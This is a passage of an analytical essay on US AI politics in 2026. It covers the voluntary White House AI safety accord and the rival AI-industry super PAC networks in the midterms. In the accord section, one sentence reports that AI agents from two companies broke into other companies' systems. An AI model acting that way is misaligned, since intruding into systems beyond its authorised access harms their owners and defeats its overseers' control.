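Few of these politicians clearly changed their beliefs. Greene opposed a clause she had overlooked. Blackburn reversed herself twice in about two days, but she wanted to protect children and performers throughout and changed only her view of whether the deal would do so. She did not object to preemption in principle. IAPP quotes her as saying that Congress should pass "federally pre-emptive legislation" on child safety before it blocked state laws. Trahan accepted preemption in exchange for audits, which she could have done without changing her beliefs.

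Cruz had warned about AI becoming superhuman and "going rogue", and in 2025 the Alliance for Secure AI planned advertisements reminding conservatives of his warnings. His earlier fear did not lead him to support state regulation. He may have stopped worrying, or decided that losing to China was a greater danger.

Trump changed his position the most. He began his second term by revoking Biden's AI order, spent 2025 trying to stop states from regulating AI, and by June 2026 wanted federal agencies to examine new models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes officials who had sneered at safety concerns but were now close to "a mild panic", as the National Security Agency used a new AI model to search Microsoft products for vulnerabilities. Public anger over data centres was also turning his own supporters against his AI policy. Because the technology advanced at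 the same time as his party's seats came under threat, the timing doesn't show how much of his shift came from fear of social harm and how much from fear of backlash.

Donations don't explain the change well, because AI executives were already among the largest donors to MAGA Inc. in 2025. But donations may explain why every federal commitment that Trump asked of AI developers in 2026 was still voluntary.

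### Rodrik's forecast

The economist Dani Rodrik anticipated the conflict in February 2025, when he wrote in Project Syndicate that Trump's supporters now included a "techno-right" alongside economic nationalists, Wall Street financiers and conventional Republicans. He thought their competing agendas would probably "trigger open conflict, causing the Trump coalition to implode".

The first half of that forecast has proved very accurate. Some conflict was easy to predict, because Bannon had already quarrelled with Musk over immigration, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech shifts right, somewhat, but minus the Old Guard’s views on trade*. But the two wings also fought openly over the moratorium, an important law, and again over model testing in May 2026. Nguyen also reports that populists inside the White House helped drive Musk out in 2025.

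However, the coalition has not collapsed in the way Rodrik described, even though Republicans lost both houses of Congress in November 2026. Its populist wing was able to block preemption in Congress, where a few Republican votes were enough. Technology investors had more success with the president, who could sign an order without a vote. The New Atlantis essay calls the alliance between technologists and traditionalists dead, but it also says that the technology industry is "in the driver's seat" of the administration. Bannon was still petitioning Trump in May 2026, which suggests he was an unhappy ally rather than an opponent.

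### Why companies signed voluntary promises

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", which means a court cannot enforce it. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

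With the midterm elections five weeks away, the companies had good reasons to offer something. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. In a September poll quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good.

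A small calculation shows why a company might oppose binding rules and still sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping the promises costs $20 million a year and a strict federal law would cost $500 million. If the accord lowers the chance of that law from 30 percent to 20 percent, its expected saving is

$500 million × 0.10 = $50 million a year.

The company comes out $30 million ahead even if it cares nothing about safety. It would prefer that only its competitors made the promises, since those would make a law less likely for every company. Trump made that difficult by bringing all the companies together.

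This reasoning fits the view that established companies were protecting their position, but only by resisting rules. The accord could hardly raise rivals' costs, because it places no duties on companies that did not sign. Fear of backlash explains the timing better than either motive, since the companies signed after a series of embarrassing failures and shortly before an election.

Fear of social harm is harder to test as a motive here because the promises required so little. A company that feared such harm would want binding rules, since a careless competitor could break a voluntary promise and gain ground. Amodei's comment is consistent with that fear. But such a company would also sign a weak agreement if it could get nothing stronger, so the executives' signatures, including his, are almost no evidence of their motives. Some may only have wanted to please a president who could restrict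 their exports or cancel their contracts.

The December follow-up made the promises more specific. By the end of that month, each company was to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Minimum internal standards were due by 31 January 2027, and each company aimed to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could receive its first report a year after hiring an auditor and still meet every agreed date.

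## The 2026 midterms: two rival networks of AI money

The White House accord was voluntary, and only Congress could replace it with binding national rules. By the time the companies signed it, people in the AI industry had spent a year trying to influence who would sit in the next Congress. Most of their money went through two networks of campaign committees. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook, while Public First wants stronger safeguards.

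### Leading the Future

Leading the Future began in August 2025, the month after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. Fortune (2025) reported that it had $100 million and would support AI-friendly candidates of both parties in state and national races. Its leaders are Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, and Josh Vlasto, who had been a spokesman for the crypto fund Fairshake. Like Fairshake, its lead committee passes money to a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican arm, American Mission. A linked nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and doesn't have to name its donors. In October 2026 a new committee, Building the Future, began running ads for candidates who favour data centres.

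Four people supplied about 99 percent of the money that these super PACs reported. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in Molly White's tracker. Ron Conway, who had broken with Fairshake over its spending in Ohio, was one of the smaller donors.

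The network's ads rarely dealt with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. The same few donors paid for an ad telling Utah Democrats that Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA" and one calling Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". The closest another Gober ad came to mentioning AI was a line about technology investment to "defeat China" (Texas Tribune, 2026). Public First's committees also ran ads that praised or attacked Trump, depending on the audience, and left AI out.

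### Public First, Meta and the Guardrails Alliance

Public First started a few months after Leading the Future, to counter it. Two former House members, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead the group. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, funds three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First PAC passes most of its money to the other two.

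The two networks disagree less than their names and advertising budgets suggest. Leading the Future says it wants a national law with guardrails. Public First Action accepts that a national law might override state laws, but opposes federal efforts to block state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", in Anthropic's words (quoted in WYSU, 2026). They differ mainly over how strict the national law should be and what states may do until it passes.

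Voters can learn less about who funds Public First. Its three super PACs took in roughly $30 million from outside, about four fifths of it from the nonprofit, which keeps its donors' names private. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calls this ironic because one of the group's priorities is to make AI companies more transparent. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $40 million on condition that none of it went to elections, so formally, other donors paid for all the campaigning.

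Anthropic's employees also donated under their own names. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists more than $3.1 million from them to Public First PAC, including $1 million from Dario Amodei. The total is much smaller than the Brockmans' $25 million.

Meta concentrated on the states, which have passed most of the country's binding AI laws. In June 2026, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, listed the Meta committees Forge the Future, for state races in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow, for Illinois. Two more had done nothing yet, but one held $45 million and the other, META California, held $20 million. Meta's committees had spent only $1.9 million in total. A California legislator considering sponsoring an AI bill would probably have known about the $20 million, even if Meta never spent it.

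The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded by Democratic organisers and funded by technology workers, is much smaller. It supports candidates who want stricter safety rules and protection for workers. It had raised $741,778 by the end of June and hoped to reach $15 million, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026).

### Raised, pledged, transferred and spent

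Published totals for Leading the Future range from about $50 million to more than $140 million, mostly because they measure different things.

The largest announced totals seem to include money that was promised but not yet paid. The $100 million in the launch announcement matches $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz plus the $50 million the Brockmans had committed, but the filings show that only $25 million had arrived by then. In January 2026 the group said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. NOTUS, a Washington news site, found $50.3 million in the lead committee's filing for the same period. By April the announced total had passed $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Since January it had risen by about $15 million, but Andreessen and Horowitz's side had paid in $25 million, so the January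 total probably included some of their money before it arrived. It may also have included the Brockmans' second $25 million, which never arrived.

Nonprofits account for another part of the gap. NOTUS explains that a nonprofit can run an ad about a candidate's record on AI without reporting it to the FEC, as long as the ad avoids words such as "elect" or "defeat". The nonprofit then has to tell the tax authorities only how much it raised that year.

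Transfers between the network's committees can also inflate its totals, because the same money is counted twice. Think Big had reported raising $25 million by mid-October, but $24.5 million of that came from Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). American Mission had received at least $20 million the same way. The three committees' receipts add up to about $120 million, but only about $76 million had come from outside the network. Koltai writes that filings show $125 million from the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz, but that figure probably either counts transfers twice or repeats the total the group announced. The network had $34 million left near the end of the campaign, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). If it had received $125 million, it would have spent about $91 million by then, more than twice what it reported spending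 on candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Announced total, including nonprofits | More than $140 million (April 2026) | More than $80 million (June 2026), before Anthropic's second $20 million |
| Money the super PACs received, counted once | About $76 million | About $30 million |
| Spent for or against federal candidates | $37.6 million | $26.4 million |

The Public First figure is the sum of spending by its two party arms, as listed in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Together the two networks spent $64 million on federal candidates. All AI super PACs combined spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to White's tracker (cited in Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Smaller committees probably spent most of the other $15 million.

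Some recipients of the money remain unknown. Bot Mutiny cites a finding by The Intercept that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, so its reports list those companies rather than the firms that made or broadcast the ads. The Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed a complaint alleging that Think Big and American Mission were unlawfully concealing whom they paid. The FEC would have to rule on the complaint, but it has no quorum.

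### New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a former computer engineer, co-authored New York's RAISE Act as a member of the State Assembly. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Like California's SB 53, the act places few requirements on small companies.

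In 2026 Bores ran in the Democratic primary for the Manhattan House seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. Leading the Future made him its main target, much as Fairshake had done with Katie Porter. Unlike Porter, Bores had rival groups defending him. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million supporting him by mid-June. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of Ripple and an investor in Anthropic, had pledged another $3.5 million.

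*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept, puts the two networks' spending on Bores at $21.3 million. Stan's figures, published in The Next Web a week later, add up to about $23 million.

| Source | Against Bores | For Bores | Groups counted as supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation Needed | $8.2 million | $13.2 million | Public First |
| Stan | More than $8.1 million | About $15 million | Public First |
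| Transformer | $8.16 million | $15.03 million | Public First |
| Fearn | About $8.2 million | More than $19 million | All groups favouring safeguards |

The sources agree on what Leading the Future spent but differ by nearly $2 million on what Jobs and Democracy PAC spent to help Bores. The Intercept's total matches White's figures. White and Transformer both use FEC data, but super PACs have to report late spending within 24 hours and often correct those reports afterwards, so one tracker may have counted a purchase twice or the other may have missed one. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, corrected reports automatically replace the originals, which is a modest reason to prefer the higher figure. Fearn's total is larger because it includes other groups, such as Dream NYC, which spent about $2.5 million.

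Bores lost on 23 June, finishing second to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Leading the Future had spent $8 million on a race that another supporter of AI regulation won.

It is also unclear whether the ads caused Bores's defeat, and he might have done worse if Leading the Future had ignored him. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI rules, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the group attacked him, and that the backlash took him to within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has an interest in saying so, and a candidate who starts a long campaign with single-digit support may rise for many reasons. But the attacks brought Bores national attention, and groups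 favouring safeguards spent about $2.30 to help him for every dollar that Leading the Future spent against him.

The attack may still have been meant as a warning to other legislators. Bores complained during the campaign that it would deter them. But a legislator who studied the race might conclude that an attack from one network brings a larger sum from the other. In Utah, Doug Fiefia had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and campaigned against AI super PAC money. He won his state Senate race on the same day Bores lost.

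### The revolt at OpenAI

At a tense meeting in May, OpenAI employees confronted Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, about Brockman's donation, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. They wanted the company to explain its relationship with the super PAC.

OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) on 1 June. It wrote that it had never donated to a super PAC, candidate or campaign, and that the Brockmans had given in a personal capacity. It also said that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI", and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations". It criticised astroturfing, the practice of making a paid campaign look like a popular movement. Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors had been running anonymous accounts on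 X.

The statement reassured some employees but left out Lehane's role in setting up the network. OpenAI concedes that he "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up" and says he is no longer involved. Transformer reports that people in AI policy think he also chose Vlasto to help run it. This claim is hearsay, though neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied it when asked.

Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, provided the most damaging evidence. He told Transformer by text message in May that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI. Leamer may have used the company's name as shorthand for Brockman, but outsiders can't check because his group doesn't publish its donors.

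OpenAI also said that the Brockmans had not donated to Build American AI. This seems to be true only of direct gifts. Leading the Future gave the nonprofit $5 million in 2025, and half of Leading the Future's money that year came from the Brockmans.

The network's positions then moved closer to OpenAI's. In 2025 it had spent $10 million on a campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws. In 2026, after OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, Build American AI endorsed it too, and Leading the Future came out in favour of the RAISE Act, whose co-author it had spent $8 million opposing. Andreessen Horowitz did not make the same shift, and another group it backs opposed both measures. This is some evidence that OpenAI still had influence over the network. But SB 315 had already passed the legislature when Build American AI endorsed it, and supporting a bill that has already passed is an easy way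 to look moderate before an election.

In mid-June Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time". *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) relays the message from the New York Times, which did not make it public until the end of September. In July, Fearn reported that seven OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to the Guardrails Alliance. One of them, the research engineer Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 to the alliance and the same amount to Dream NYC. He said that four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that held companies accountable.

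The Guardrails Alliance attributed Brockman's decision to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, and Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, gives the staff most of the credit. Employees probably did influence him, but Leading the Future had said in February that the second $25 million would arrive by the end of March, so it was already late when they confronted Lehane in May. Brockman may also have had his own doubts, since he said in May that he didn't agree with all of the group's spending.

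In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He had good reason to play down a campaign that had embarrassed his company, but the election a few weeks later largely proved him right.

### The general election

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and much less afterwards. Leading the Future had put $7.4 million into general election races by 26 October. Sledge calculated that 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and the rest to primaries and safe seats.

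By election day the share was probably higher. Two of Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. That alone is more than 7 percent of the $64 million the two networks spent over the whole cycle. About half of the money for Graham came from Building the Future, which started advertising only in mid-October, so much of it may have come too late for Sledge's count.

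Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Before the vote, Rick Claypool of Public Citizen had told Sledge that AI companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Carson had made a similar forecast to NOTUS in January, saying that everyone has a view on AI and that Leading the Future couldn't count on a complacent public.

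Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost. Those losses are weak evidence about AI, because Republicans lost almost all the close races. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) measures how much of each group's general election spending supported a winner or opposed a loser.

| Group | Spent in decided races | Share on the winning side |
|---|---|---|
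| SLF PAC, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans | $345.1 million | 3% |
| WinSenate, for Senate Democrats | $281.5 million | 100% |
| Defend American Jobs, the crypto industry's Republican arm | $72.5 million | 22% |
| All outside groups | $3.2 billion | 44% |

SLF PAC spent more than five times as much as both AI networks combined and hardly won anything. Leading the Future spent half of its election money supporting Republicans, and Graham would very likely have lost even without a dispute over data centres. Likewise, some of the Democrats Think Big supported would have won without its help.

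Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and that the industry's groups had done poorly while those favouring safety had done well. The first judgement is easier to defend, because a candidate's party predicted the result much better than either network's support did.

### What the money bought

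Leading the Future backed many winners in the primaries, but several were never in danger. American Mission spent $747,550 on Gober and $511,025 on another Texas Republican. Both won more than half the vote in the first round, according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*.

The strongest case that AI money changed a result is in North Carolina's 4th district, where Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee against Nida Allam, whom Bernie Sanders supported. Foushee won by just over 1,000 votes, so she would have lost if little more than 500 of her voters had switched to Allam. The spending could plausibly have made the difference. Salisbury CND's *We have a plan to expose the dark-money tricks upending our elections* (2026), a fundraising appeal for investigative journalism, says it "almost surely decided the race", which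 is too confident because sitting members usually win their primaries. It's harder to see what Public First gained for AI safety, since Sanders wants much stricter AI laws than Public First does and Allam might have voted for them too.

Spending on a safe seat can't do much to change who wins, but it can earn the winner's gratitude. Think Big spent nearly $1 million supporting Joseph Morelle and about $600,000 supporting Jimmy Panetta, both Democrats already in the House. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and these members will vote on any AI bill. If they help to weaken one, the spending may have achieved more than the election results suggest. But members who already agreed with Leading the Future would vote the same way without the money, so their votes would be weak evidence that it influenced them.

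Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million left. It can use the money as a threat in 2028, but the threat is weaker than Fairshake's was after 2024. Fairshake could boast that it had ended Porter's career in Congress, while Leading the Future didn't publicly celebrate when Bores lost.

### Interests, beliefs and public anger

Many of the largest donations fit more than one motive. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in AI companies, and their firm has long opposed state AI laws, so their $50 million went to a group that served both their business and their general dislike of regulation. The motives of donors who work at Anthropic are similarly hard to separate. Many Anthropic employees own shares in the company, and they gave to candidates who want stricter AI rules, which the company also calls for.

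The donations from OpenAI's staff are better evidence of belief. These employees gave to the other side even though they have much the same financial interest in OpenAI's success as Brockman, and far less money. They also risked annoying the president of their company. Todor Markov, who works in Meta's superintelligence lab, gave $50,000 to each of Public First's party arms, while Meta's own committees held $65 million for state races. Donors who simply followed their employers' interests would not have made these gifts.

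OpenAI staff had given candidates more than $300,000 directly by the end of March, and many of the largest donors worked on AI safety, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. People may choose that work because they fear AI, or may come to fear it because of what they see there. Fear of social harm explains Cerón Uribe's donations much better than career interest does. A law that required more testing would make safety researchers more valuable, but few people would give away $400,000 to improve their job prospects.

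Brockman is harder to classify. His first $25 million went to a group that opposed state AI rules, as OpenAI did in 2025. By June 2026 OpenAI supported some of those rules, and the donation was hurting its standing with its own researchers, whom Anthropic was eager to hire. Ending his donations was therefore in OpenAI's interest, whatever Brockman believed about AI. The anger he was responding to came mainly from his colleagues rather than from voters.

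Fear of public anger better explains how the networks campaigned than which side the donors took. Both networks kept AI out of their ads, and Leading the Future avoided most close races once data centres became unpopular. Sledge attributes this to the public mood, although a group seeking access to future legislators would also prefer safe seats. South Carolina fits neither explanation, because the race was competitive and a group mainly afraid of voters' anger over data centres would be unlikely to have launched a new committee for data centre supporters three weeks before the election.
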